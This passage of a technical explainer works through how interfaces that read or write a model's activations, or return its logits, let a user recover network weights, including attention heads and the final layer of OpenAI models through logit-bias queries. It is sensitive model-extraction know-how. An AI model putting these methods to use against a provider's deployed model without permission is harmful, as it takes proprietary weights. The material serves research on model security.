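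Accuracy also depends on the size of the written vectors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values near 100 are 0.5 apart. If a pre-activation is near 100 and the weight is 0.02, adding eⱼ will usually not change the reading, but adding 1,000eⱼ changes it by about 20, which determines the weight to within roughly 0.0005. Large writes reduce accuracy when a tanh layer is read after the nonlinearity, because they push neurons to where the curve is flat. In the 2 by 2 layer, writing (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0) lowers the second neuron's pre-activation from 2 to 0.5. The user then has to divide by a smaller step, but the largest possible error in the weight still falls from about 17 times the reading error to about 7 times.

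Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, prove a bound that shows what attackers without write access are up against. Their method finds the direction of a neuron's weights from points where the neuron switches between off and on. If θ is the angle between the recovered direction and the true one, then

sin θ ≤ 2ε/δ

where ε measures the error in the attacker's equations, and δ is small if the equations barely constrain some direction. Earlier layers affect both quantities, because they determine which vectors reach the neuron, and mistakes in recovering them add to ε. A user who writes the layer's input directly can choose vectors that make δ large, and the earlier layers contribute nothing to ε.

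For the same reason, the user can start with any layer. Reading alone also allows this if the interface returns both the layer's input and its output, but a user who writes the input only needs to read the output. Attackers who see only the network's outputs usually have to work upwards from the first layer. The algorithm in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), for example, recovers layer k only once it has the layers before it, apart from some signs. Attackers who see more of the computation still face this difficulty if they can't write to deeper layers. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that infers a neuron's state from how the code for its activation function runs. The attacker needs n + 1 equations per neuron, but can directly choose only the values entering the first layer.

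Normalisation complicates this. Most language models rescale vectors on their way into a layer, so the vector that reaches W may not be the one the user wrote.

### Keeping a ReLU neuron switched on

If a user reads a ReLU layer after the nonlinearity, writing unit vectors as inputs may leave some neurons off, so that they read only zero. The user can instead start from a point c where the target neuron is on and step from there. A step of size t along coordinate j changes the pre-activation by twⱼ. If that switches the neuron off, wⱼ must be negative, so a step in the opposite direction raises the pre-activation. At least one of c + teⱼ and c − teⱼ therefore gives a positive reading, however large t is.

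The user also needs a starting point where the neuron is on. If w·c isn't zero, a large enough number s makes s(w·c) outweigh the bias, so the neuron is on at either sc or −sc. If the user chooses c at random and every neuron has nonzero weights, then with probability one, each neuron in the layer is on at one of these two points for large enough s. The user can't know in advance how large s has to be, but can double it until every neuron has given a positive reading.

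In the 2 by 2 layer with ReLU in place of tanh, the starting points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are already enough.

| Written input | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2.5 |
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 2.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 3.5 | 0 |

The first three rows give the second neuron's weights, 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and its bias, 2.5 − 3 − 0.5 = −1. For the first neuron, moving from (−1, −1) to (0, −1) raises the reading by 1, so w₁ = 1. Moving to (−1, 0) switches the neuron off, but the opposite step, to (−1, −2), raises the reading by 2, so w₂ = −2. The bias is then 1.5 − (−1 + 2) = 0.5.

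Apart from the search for s, the whole layer takes between 2n + 2 and 4n + 2 writes, depending on how many steps the user has to reverse. The lower figure equals the average number of samples needed to read a neuron that is on half the time. Unlike the number of samples needed for reading, the number of writes doesn't depend on how often a neuron fires on natural inputs. Reading the sparse language model would take more than 180 times as many samples as reading one with an invertible σ, but writing would take only about two to four times as many. The same method works for SiLU, because each positive SiLU reading comes from only one pre-activation.

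Extraction from outputs often misses neurons that are rarely active. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovered networks of width 16 with up to six hidden layers, except for dead and almost-dead neurons. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) distinguishes unreachable weights from those that just take more work to recover. When its attack used twice as many critical points, coverage rose from 71.35% to 79.53% in a model without unreachable active weights, but only from 74.12% to 74.78% in another model. Writing activations can switch on neurons that no ordinary input activates, so it can recover weights that don't affect the network's normal behaviour. The exception is a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero and whose bias isn't positive. It returns zero for every input, so the size of its bias remains unknown.

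An interface might accept only values that the previous layer could have produced, which after a ReLU means no negative numbers. A neuron with only negative weights and a negative bias would then stay off for every permitted write. It would also stay off in normal use, so a copy could leave it out. For two-layer networks, Daniely and Granot similarly allow only non-negative queries and require the copy to match only on non-negative inputs.

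### Writing inside and reading only the final output

Some interfaces might accept writes but return only the final output. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a protected encoder turns data into vectors and a deployed predictor accepts such vectors and returns only predictions. According to the paper, repeated queries could let an attacker train a copy of the predictor. If the predictor were a single linear layer that returned its raw outputs, querying it with n + 1 chosen vectors would be enough to recover it exactly. The encoder would remain unknown because these queries bypass it.

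With write access at every layer, the user can recover the whole network from the top down. The last layer is usually linear, so writing the zero vector and the unit vectors to its input recovers its weights W_L and bias b_L. The user then writes vectors one layer further down and sees y = W_L h + b_L, where h is the activation they want to know. If W_L has at least as many rows as columns, and its columns are independent, there is only one solution:

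h = (W_LᵀW_L)⁻¹W_Lᵀ(y − b_L)

This gives the user the equivalent of read access to h, so they can recover the next layer in the usual way and then invert it. With tanh, each upper layer has to be at least as wide as its input. With ReLU, only positive outputs can be inverted, so the active neurons alone must determine the layer's input. If half the neurons are active, the layer has to be about twice as wide as its input. Reading errors can grow at every inversion, which makes the method less accurate for layers far below the output.

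Attackers who recover layers in order from the input need the opposite shape, with widths that don't increase towards the output. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers a class of deep polynomial networks this way from outputs alone. A user with write access could test a layer on a chosen vector by writing it in directly. Without that access, the attack works backwards through the layers already recovered to find a network input that produces the vector. Working backwards also requires weight matrices of full column rank and, in some cases, complex-valued inputs, whose outputs the attack reconstructs from several real-valued queries.

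When the upper layers narrow, a single output can't determine the whole activation. The 2-2-1 network from the first section has the output 3h₁ − h₂ + 1. At the input (2, 1) the output is 10, so 3h₁ − h₂ = 9. The correct activation (4, 3) satisfies this equation, but so do (3, 0) and (5, 6).

If the interface lets users overwrite individual neurons, they can get around this by fixing all but one of them. With h₂ set to 0, the output at (2, 1) is 13, so h₁ = 4. With h₁ set to 0, the output is −2, so h₂ = 3. In a deeper network, the user leaves one path from the target neuron to the output free and fixes every other neuron in the layers it passes through. For tanh, if no weight on the path is zero, the output then always rises or always falls as the target neuron's value rises, so each output corresponds to only one value. For ReLU, the user must also choose fixed values that keep the neurons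 on the path active.

Narrowing therefore requires more samples, but the weights can still be recovered. A network with one output number gives one equation per run, so a layer with n inputs and m neurons takes m(n + 1) runs, as many as it has parameters. With K outputs, the user can speed this up for the layer just below the top by leaving K neurons free at once, if the corresponding columns of W_L are linearly independent.

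This strategy of fixing everything off the path comes from research on circuits. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2008), in *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries*, study learners who can set any wires inside a circuit but observe only its output. One motivation is genetics, where experimenters can disable or overexpress a gene. Earlier work in this model showed that these learners can do more than those who see only inputs and outputs, but less than those who can observe every wire. The 2008 algorithm works backwards from the output, looking for settings of the other wires that let a change in one wire reach the output.

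Angluin and colleagues' query counts don't carry over to neural networks. For a circuit with n wires, s possible values per wire and at most k inputs per gate, their bound is of order n²ᵏ⁺¹s²ᵏ⁺². That is far too many queries for a neuron with a thousand inputs, but the bound allows each gate to compute any function, whereas a neuron with a known σ is described by one weight per input and a bias. Their results on shortcuts, which are connections that skip over part of a longer path, are more relevant. The bound applies only to circuits without shortcuts. Their method can handle a limited number with more work, and they give evidence that the problem becomes intractable when there is no limit. Many modern networks have connections that skip layers. If the user can't overwrite what these connections carry, fixing the neurons in between no longer isolates a single path.

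Some interfaces may only let users overwrite the whole activation vector at one point. The layers above that point then form a smaller network that the user can query only through its outputs. For two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs, m hidden neurons and one output, Daniely and Granot prove that their method recovers the function, though not necessarily the original weights, with on the order of md + m log(1/δ) queries. Here δ measures how far the network is from certain degenerate cases.

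### What each kind of access recovers

The table gives the number of samples for one layer with n inputs and m neurons, and for an example where both are 1,000. The numbers hold if readings are exact and, in the rows where the user reads only the final outputs, if the user already knows the layers above.

| Access | What it recovers | Samples | n = m = 1,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only, invertible σ | W and b, if the natural inputs have full rank | n + 1 | 1,001 | Theorem by Sarangi and colleagues, for almost all weights |
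| Read only, ReLU | Neurons that fire often enough, here on a fraction p of samples | about (n + 1)/p | 100,100 for p = 1% | Short derivation |
| Write only, invertible σ, upper layers invertible | W and b | n + 1 | 1,001 | Short derivation |
| Write only, invertible σ, one output number, individual neurons fixed | W and b | m(n + 1) | 1,001,000 | Short derivation, with a strategy from Angluin and colleagues |
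| Read and write, invertible σ | W and b, whatever the natural inputs | n + 1 | 1,001 | Short derivation, with the points that Daniely and Granot use at the network's input |
| Read the output and add to an unknown input, invertible σ | W but not b | n + 1 | 1,001 | Short derivation |
| Read and write, ReLU | Every neuron with a nonzero incoming weight | 2n + 2 to 4n + 2, plus the search for s | 2,002 to 4,002 | Short derivation |

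## Does the method work on transformers?

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all language models, splits a text into tokens, represents each token as a vector of d numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Most of a block's weights are in ordinary matrices. If the interface has a hook point on each side of every matrix, the linear equations are the same as for a simple network, and easier to set up because there is no σ to undo. Recovering the weights is harder when the interface shows only the input and output of a larger part, such as a whole attention layer, because each output then depends on several matrices.

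### The parts of a block

A typical transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Each of these layers adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A normalisation step rescales the input to each layer. The table lists the parts in order for a design common in recent language models.

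| Part | Computation | Readings that give linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | gⱼxⱼ/r for each entry j, where r is the root mean square of x and gⱼ is a learned gain | Its input and output |
| Attention | Queries W_Q x, keys W_K x and values W_V x for every token, then W_O times a weighted average of the values | The input and output of each of the four matrices |
| Residual addition | x plus the attention result | None, as it has no weights |
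| Normalisation | As before, with different gains | Its input and output |
| Gated feed-forward layer | W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry | The input and output of each of the three matrices |
| Residual addition | x plus the feed-forward result | None, as it has no weights |

Research interfaces already offer hook points this fine-grained. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a library that gives access to the input and output of every module, the unit from which programmers build PyTorch models, and each matrix is usually its own module. The three Llama neurons in their example are entries in the input to W_down.

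Many recent models leave out biases, so recovering a matrix with n inputs requires n independent samples instead of n + 1. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 samples for each matrix, though the earlier warning about natural inputs still applies.

### What normalisation does to a written vector

If the hook point comes before the normalisation, a written vector changes before it reaches W. With four entries and gains of 1, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 1/2, so it becomes (2, 0, 0, 0). The vector (10, 0, 0, 0) also becomes (2, 0, 0, 0). The user can still choose the input's direction but not its length, and so can't reduce the effect of rounding by writing larger vectors. The loss is modest because normalisation already gives a unit vector a length of √d, which is 64 when d = 4,096. The zero vector stays zero because implementations add a small constant to the mean square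 to avoid dividing by zero.

When the normalisation has gains gⱼ, writing eⱼ returns √d·gⱼ times column j of W. If the interface doesn't show the vector between the normalisation and the matrix, the user learns the product of the gain and the column but can't separate them, because doubling the gain and halving the column would leave the output unchanged. A copy of the model built from these products works equally well. If the interface does show that vector, a single reading on an input without zeros gives every gain.

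Adding a vector to an unknown activation no longer isolates a column of W, because the activation is normalised before W is applied. Suppose the stream holds (1, 1, 1, 1), which normalisation leaves unchanged, and the user adds (2, 0, 0, 0). Normalisation turns the sum, (3, 1, 1, 1), into about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so all four entries of the input to W change. The user has to know the original vector to work out that input.

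Older models often use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the vector's mean, so its entries add up to zero before the gains apply. Once the gains are multiplied into W, adding the same constant to every entry in a row of W doesn't change the output, so the user can't determine that constant.

### A gated layer with fewer hook points

Suppose the interface shows the input to W_down but not the outputs of W_gate and W_up. Each reading is then a product of two unknown quantities. For one neuron, let a be its entry in W_gate x and b its entry in W_up x. SiLU(a) equals a·s(a), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid, so the reading is p = ab·s(a). If the user writes −x instead of x, both a and b change sign, and the reading becomes p′ = ab·s(−a). The ratio s(a)/s(−a) equals eᵃ, and s(a) + s(−a) equals 1. Therefore

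a = ln(p/p′)

b = (p + p′)/a

With a = 2 and b = 3, the readings are 5.285 and 0.715. Their ratio is 7.39, whose natural logarithm gives a = 2, and their sum is ab = 6, which gives b = 3. Since a and b are both linear in x, writing d linearly independent vectors and their negatives recovers all of W_gate and W_up. The derivation assumes that the layer has no biases and that neither a nor b is zero. It also works from a hook point before the normalisation in the table, because negating the input to that normalisation exactly negates its output. Accuracy suffers when a is far from zero, because one reading almost vanishes. At a = 20, p′ is about two billionths of p.

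### What attention hides

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. If the queries of a head have k entries, the head gives token j the score xᵢᵀMxⱼ when it computes the result for token i, where

M = W_QᵀW_K/√k

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If aᵢⱼ is the weight of token j, the head's result for token i is

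aᵢ₁Cx₁ + aᵢ₂Cx₂ + … + aᵢₙCxₙ

where C = W_O W_V and n is now the number of tokens. The layer adds up the results of its heads.

The four matrices appear only in these two products. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves M unchanged. More generally, the user can't distinguish W_Q and W_K from SW_Q and (Sᵀ)⁻¹W_K for any invertible k by k matrix S, because the two changes cancel. The same goes for W_V and W_O. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) showed that these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve the layer's function, if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same M. According to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), the ambiguity remains whether or not the surrounding block has residual connections and normalisation.

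The changes of factors leave few weights undetermined. A layer with d = 4,096 and 32 heads of width 128 has about 67 million weights in its four matrices, and about a million of them, or 1.6%, are undetermined. In models that use grouped-query attention, several heads share a key matrix and a value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that those heads must also share one change of factors, so fewer weights are undetermined in these models.

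The ambiguity also depends on how the model encodes token order. Some models add a position vector to each token, which only shifts the layer's input and doesn't change the ambiguity. Rotary encoding, now widely used, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on W_QᵀRW_K, where R is a known rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that changes to the query and key matrices then cancel only if they commute with these rotations. For a head of width 128, this reduces the freedom in those matrices from 16,384 numbers to 128. The freedom in the value and output matrices stays the same.

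All this applies to a user who sees only an attention layer's inputs and outputs. A user who can also read the queries, keys and values can determine W_Q, W_K and W_V exactly, just as reading the hidden neurons in a simple network fixed their order and scale.

### One head from d + 1 inputs

Sarangi and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers M and C for a single head from the layer's inputs and outputs. The softmax weights must add up to 1, so when the input is a single token x, that token gets a weight of 1 whatever its score, and the output is Cx. Feeding in the d unit vectors one at a time therefore returns the columns of C.

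One more input, made up of the zero vector and the d unit vectors, gives M. The user already knows C, and so knows the vector that each token contributes to the average. The output for token i then gives d linear equations in the d + 1 attention weights, and the last equation is that the weights add up to 1. Softmax weights are proportional to e raised to the scores, and the zero vector always has a score of zero, so the score of token j is the logarithm of the ratio of its weight to the zero vector's weight. When token i is eᵢ and token j is eⱼ, that score is entry (i, j) of M.

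For example, a head with d = 2 might have C = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] and M = [[0.693, 0], [1.386, 1.609]]. The following three inputs recover it.

| Input tokens | Token whose output the user reads | Output | Weights of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | – |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | – |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.25, 0.25) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| The same | (0, 1) | (1.3, 0.5) | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |

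The first two outputs are the columns of C. In the third row, only the token (0, 1) contributes to the second entry of the output, so its weight is 0.25. The first entry is twice the weight of (1, 0) plus 0.25, so the weight of (1, 0) is 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for the zero vector. The first row of M is therefore ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.693 and ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. The last row of the table gives ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 5 = 1.609 in the same way.

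The algorithm requires C to have full rank. If the second row of C were zero, the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would give the output (1.25, 0), but so would 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45. Shorter inputs solve this problem because there are fewer weights to find. When C has rank r, an input of r + 1 tokens is usually short enough.

Zero and unit vectors make the arithmetic easy, but any tokens will do as long as the user knows them and they are varied enough. If z₁, …, z_{d+1} are the tokens of the long input, the equations become

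ln(aᵢⱼ/aᵢ₁) = zᵢᵀM(zⱼ − z₁)

which are still linear in M. This also takes care of normalisation, provided the user can read or compute the vectors that come out of it.

Language models usually have a causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. With this mask, the token eᵢ in the long input above would give only the entries of M up to the diagonal. Repeating the input with the unit vectors in reverse order gives the others, so d + 2 inputs are enough. The first token of every text attends only to itself, so its output gives an equation for C without a special one-token query. But many models put the same start marker first in every text, so the user needs write access to vary that token's vector. With rotary encoding, the logarithms depend on a different matrix W_QᵀRW_K at each distance between tokens, so the user has to vary the distances as well. Hook points on the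 queries and keys avoid all these complications.

### Several heads and several layers

With more than one head, one-token inputs reveal only the sum of the heads' C matrices. Separating the heads takes inputs in which their attention weights differ. Sarangi and colleagues use three tokens, q + tv, q and q. For the token q, a head gives the odd token a weight of

eˢ/(2 + eˢ), where s = t·qᵀMv

As t varies, each head traces a curve, and the curves of heads with different values of qᵀMv are linearly independent, so no linear combination of the others can reproduce one of them. Agreement on all three-token inputs therefore implies agreement on inputs of every length.

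Their theorem for a whole stack of attention layers needs

N = d(2h + 1) + 1

inputs, where h is the greatest number of heads in any layer. If h is at least 2, these are d inputs with one token, d(h + 1) with three, d(h − 1) with 1 + d/h, and one last input with three. All but the last narrow the possibilities for each layer down to a list that is at most countable. The last input then rules out every candidate on the list that computes a different function. With a single head, the proof uses only d + 1 of the 3d + 1 inputs in the formula.

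As with simple networks, the number of inputs needed doesn't depend on depth, but it does grow with the number of heads. For d = 4 and two heads, the formula gives 21 inputs. With hook points on the query, key and value matrices, four independent tokens would provide enough equations to solve for each matrix.

The theorem requires the interface to return the full vector of every token after every layer. It covers softmax attention without masks, biases or position encoding, in which every layer keeps the width d and its heads divide that width evenly. For almost every choice of inputs of the prescribed lengths and almost every set of weights, these vectors determine the function of each layer. If two heads have the same M, only the sum of their C matrices affects that function, so the user can't recover the two matrices separately. For a single attention layer, Sarangi and colleagues also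 prove a version without exceptions, in which 4dh + 1 fixed inputs distinguish any two functions, though the inputs may have to be very long.

Unlike the algorithm for one head, the multi-head theorem gives no formula for the weights. Sarangi and colleagues suggest fitting each layer separately until the error is zero, as in their experiments on simple networks. If the fit succeeds, the theorem guarantees the right function. But the fitting problem is nonlinear, and they acknowledge that a solver may not reach zero error. If a small error remains, the theorem doesn't bound how wrong the layer may be on new inputs.

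### An experiment on a two-layer stack

Sarangi and colleagues tested this approach on a randomly initialised stack of two attention layers, each with d = 4 and two heads of width 2. They used between 5 and 40 inputs, starting with four single tokens and then adding random three-token sequences. For comparison, they fitted a student network to the final outputs alone. The reconstruction was essentially exact from nine inputs when they used hidden states, but became exact only at about 31 when they used outputs alone.

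Nine inputs is well below the theorem's 21, which is possible because 21 is sufficient but not necessary. By their count, each layer has 48 independent parameters. Nine inputs return 76 numbers from each layer, so there are more equations than unknowns.

As in the tanh experiment, the outputs-only result probably reflects the difficulty of fitting as much as a lack of information. Eleven inputs return 100 output numbers, more than the whole stack's 96 independent parameters, but the student needed almost three times as many inputs. However, having more equations than parameters doesn't prove that the equations determine the parameters. Hidden states also help less here than in the ReLU experiment, where training on outputs alone never worked.

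The stack had no feed-forward layers, normalisation or residual connections, and the theorem doesn't cover them either. A user with separate hook points for these parts could handle them with the methods above, and could undo a residual connection by subtracting the layer's input from the sum. In other experiments, Sarangi and colleagues used the activations of complete transformers, with feed-forward layers and normalisation, to predict each model's test accuracy, but they didn't try to recover the weights.

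### Learning attention from outputs alone

A single attention layer turns out to be easy to recover even without access to its inside. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study one head whose output is a single number, read at the last token. A vector v takes the place of C, so a one-token input x returns v·x, and d such inputs give v. To find M, they use two tokens, u + eⱼ followed by eⱼ. With two tokens the softmax is a sigmoid, and the output is

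vⱼ + s(eⱼᵀMu)·(v·u)

Since vⱼ and v·u are known, the user can solve for the sigmoid, invert it and get a linear equation in row j of M. Recovering all the unknowns takes d² + d queries, one for each. The head with d = 2 in the worked example would take six queries instead of three, because each query returns one number instead of a vector for every token.

They also show that heads much narrower than the model need fewer queries. If M has rank at most r, a number of queries proportional to rd is enough, with a convex optimisation replacing the linear solve. For inexact answers, they prove that d² + d queries still recover the parameters to a chosen accuracy, but the error allowed in each answer shrinks as d grows. For example, if M has norm 2, the nonzero entries of v are at least 0.1 and d is 100, the bound requires each answer to be correct to within roughly 10⁻⁸ to recover M to within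 0.01.

The attention layer can still be recovered when a ReLU layer follows it, as long as neither layer has biases. Negating every token leaves the attention weights unchanged and flips the sign of the vector that enters the ReLU layer. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the output for the negated input from the output for the original input removes the nonlinearity. The same pair of inputs also works for the gated layer above. Recovering the ReLU layer requires a separate algorithm.

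Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extend the result to several heads. Each output is now a sum over heads, and they separate the terms by repeating a token. The input has one token q + u and m copies of q. After subtracting the output for q alone, a model with two heads returns

R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + c₂r₂/(m + r₂)

where the logarithm of each r is one head's qᵀMu and each c is its v·u. If m is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the results are 3.167, 2.643, 2.275 and 2, the only fraction of this form that fits is (17m + 40)/(m² + 7m + 10). Its denominator is zero at −2 and −5, so r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 5, and then c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3. With h heads, 2h values of m are enough.

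The results for one pair of vectors don't show which head is which in the results for the next pair, so Kim and Kim make extra queries with sums of vectors. A head's value of qᵀMu for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its values for u₁ and u₂, and values taken from different heads almost surely don't add up this way. Recovering M and v for every head takes 4hd² − 2h + 1 queries in total, each at most 2h + 1 tokens long, after heads with the same M are merged.

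In their experiments, which used outputs with 180 digits, the algorithm recovered every head in every run. The largest models had d = 128, eight heads and 132,096 parameters, and took 524,273 queries to recover. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, the method quickly broke down as the number of heads grew. At d = 3, it recovered 99 of 100 models with two heads, one of 100 with four heads and none with eight. At d = 8, it recovered none with four heads. They kept all other arithmetic precise, so the rounded outputs alone caused the failures.

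These results show that a single attention layer is identifiable without read access, and that a one-head layer can also be recovered efficiently this way. Read access still keeps the layers of a deep model separate and, with hook points on the individual matrices, removes the need to split a sum of heads into its terms. Both papers' outputs-only guarantees cover only one transformer layer, and they assume that the user can submit any sequence of real-valued vectors, whereas a text interface accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

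### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward layers of which only a few process each token. A matrix called the router scores every expert, and the highest-scoring experts receive the token. The router processes every token, so its inputs and scores give linear equations in its weights, but each expert provides samples only for the tokens it receives.

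As with a ReLU neuron that rarely fires, recovering an expert that has n inputs and no biases and receives a fraction p of tokens takes about n/p tokens. If each token goes to eight of 128 experts, p averages 1/16, so the average expert takes 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary feed-forward layer, and less-used experts take more. Unlike ReLU neurons that fire on different tokens, all the neurons in an expert receive the same ones. The tokens that reach an expert may resemble one another, in which case the matrix of their inputs might not have full rank even with many tokens.

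Write access again removes the dependence on p. If the interface lets the user write the expert's input directly, this bypasses the router. If the user can write only to the layer as a whole, the router may send unit vectors to the wrong expert, so the user can instead start from a vector that it sends to the right one and change it slightly in each direction. As long as the expert isn't exactly tied for selection, small enough changes don't affect the routing, and they still give a full-rank set of inputs. But because these inputs are close together, the condition number is high, so the readings have to be correspondingly precise.

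## What if an interface exposes only part of the activations?

The methods so far need each layer's full input and output vectors. Many interfaces return less, such as next-token scores, the residual stream between blocks, a few summary scores, or only a record of which neurons are on. All of these constrain the weights, and some of the resulting equations are still linear.

### Logits reveal the last layer

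A language model's last layer multiplies the final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and d is usually a few thousand, so the vector of logits is much longer than h. An interface that returns only logits exposes this layer's output but not its input.

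For example, take a model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, where W has the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden state, which the user doesn't see | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (10, 0, 5, 5) |
| B | (3, 4) | (6, 4, 7, −1) |
| C | (−3, 4) | (−6, 4, 1, −7) |

The logits for C equal those for B minus 1.2 times those for A. The logits for every further prompt are also a combination of those for A and B, because any hidden state with two entries is a combination of (5, 0) and (3, 4). The user can therefore find the model's width by collecting outputs until new ones are just combinations of the old ones.

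The outputs also reveal most of W. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the logits for A and B, then Q = WG, where the columns of G are the two hidden states. The user doesn't know G and can't work it out from more prompts, because WG applied to G⁻¹h gives the same logits as W applied to h. The d² numbers in G remain unknown, but in a real model d² is small compared with the size of W, which has d numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

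Because of rounding, real outputs are never exactly linearly dependent, which complicates the count. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the width from where the singular values of the collected outputs drop most sharply. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because at the model's default precision its hidden states have only 757 distinguishable directions.

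Commercial interfaces returned the log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens, not the logits. But they also accepted a logit bias, a number that the user can add to the logit of any chosen token. Let R be the likeliest token, and suppose the user adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the returned list. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits, so the two returned values ℓ give

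zᵢ − z_R = ℓᵢ − B − ℓ_R

where z stands for the original logits. If B = 10, ℓᵢ = −0.5 and ℓ_R = −2.5, the difference is −8. An interface that lists five tokens gives four such differences per query. Working through the vocabulary gives every logit up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

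| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding W up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the final projection matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. The attack recovers each matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G. When G was chosen to best fit the true weights, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001. The researchers did not extract the matrices of the other models they studied, in order to keep those weights secret.

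Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. From nearly 6,000 outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured width. They also proposed that customers could use the method to check whether a provider has changed a model. If the space the logits lie in changes, the last layer is different, but if the logits change and still lie in the same d-dimensional space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

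### Fitting the ellipse

The three hidden states in the example all have length 5. Real models produce a similar regularity, because they normalise the hidden state just before the last layer. (Any learned gains can count as part of W.) The user can't see the hidden states but knows that they lie on a circle, or on a sphere in higher dimensions. A matrix turns a circle into an ellipse, so the first two logits, u and v, must satisfy

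au² + buv + cv² = 1

for some fixed a, b and c. The three prompts give three linear equations:

100a = 1

36a + 24b + 16c = 1

36a − 24b + 16c = 1

The solution is a = 0.01, b = 0 and c = 0.04, an ellipse that extends 10 units from its center along one axis and 5 along the other. Since the circle has radius 5, the first two rows of W must be (2, 0) and (0, 1), up to a rotation or reflection. The other two rows follow because the third logit is always u/2 + v and the fourth u/2 − v. Fitting the ellipse therefore reduces the unknowns in G from four numbers to one angle and a possible reflection.

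Logits can't reveal the angle because, as Carlini and colleagues proved, rotating the whole residual stream of a standard transformer doesn't change any output if the matrices that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because a rotation leaves lengths unchanged. For a model of width 2,048, the ellipse would reduce the number of undetermined values from about 4.2 million to about 2.1 million.

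The linear system is hard to solve because of its size. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 unknown coefficients, plus d more if its centre isn't at zero. Carlini and colleagues knew of no efficient way to solve such large systems and didn't attempt it on OpenAI's models. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that it would take about 1.18 million samples and cost roughly $1,000 for babbage-002, and cost more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking the figure literally.

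Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse accurately on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. Their fit slightly underestimated the axes because the small constant that prevents division by zero leaves hidden states just inside the sphere. They suggest using the ellipse as a signature. A provider could share it with a trusted third party, who could then check whether the model had produced a given set of log-probabilities. A forger would have to fit the ellipse first, but the computation needed grows only polynomially in d, so the protection is much weaker than cryptography's, and they can't rule out a faster method.

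If a hook point exposed the final hidden state h alongside the logits, 1,536 independent samples would determine the last matrix of babbage-002 exactly, including the rotation.

### What providers changed

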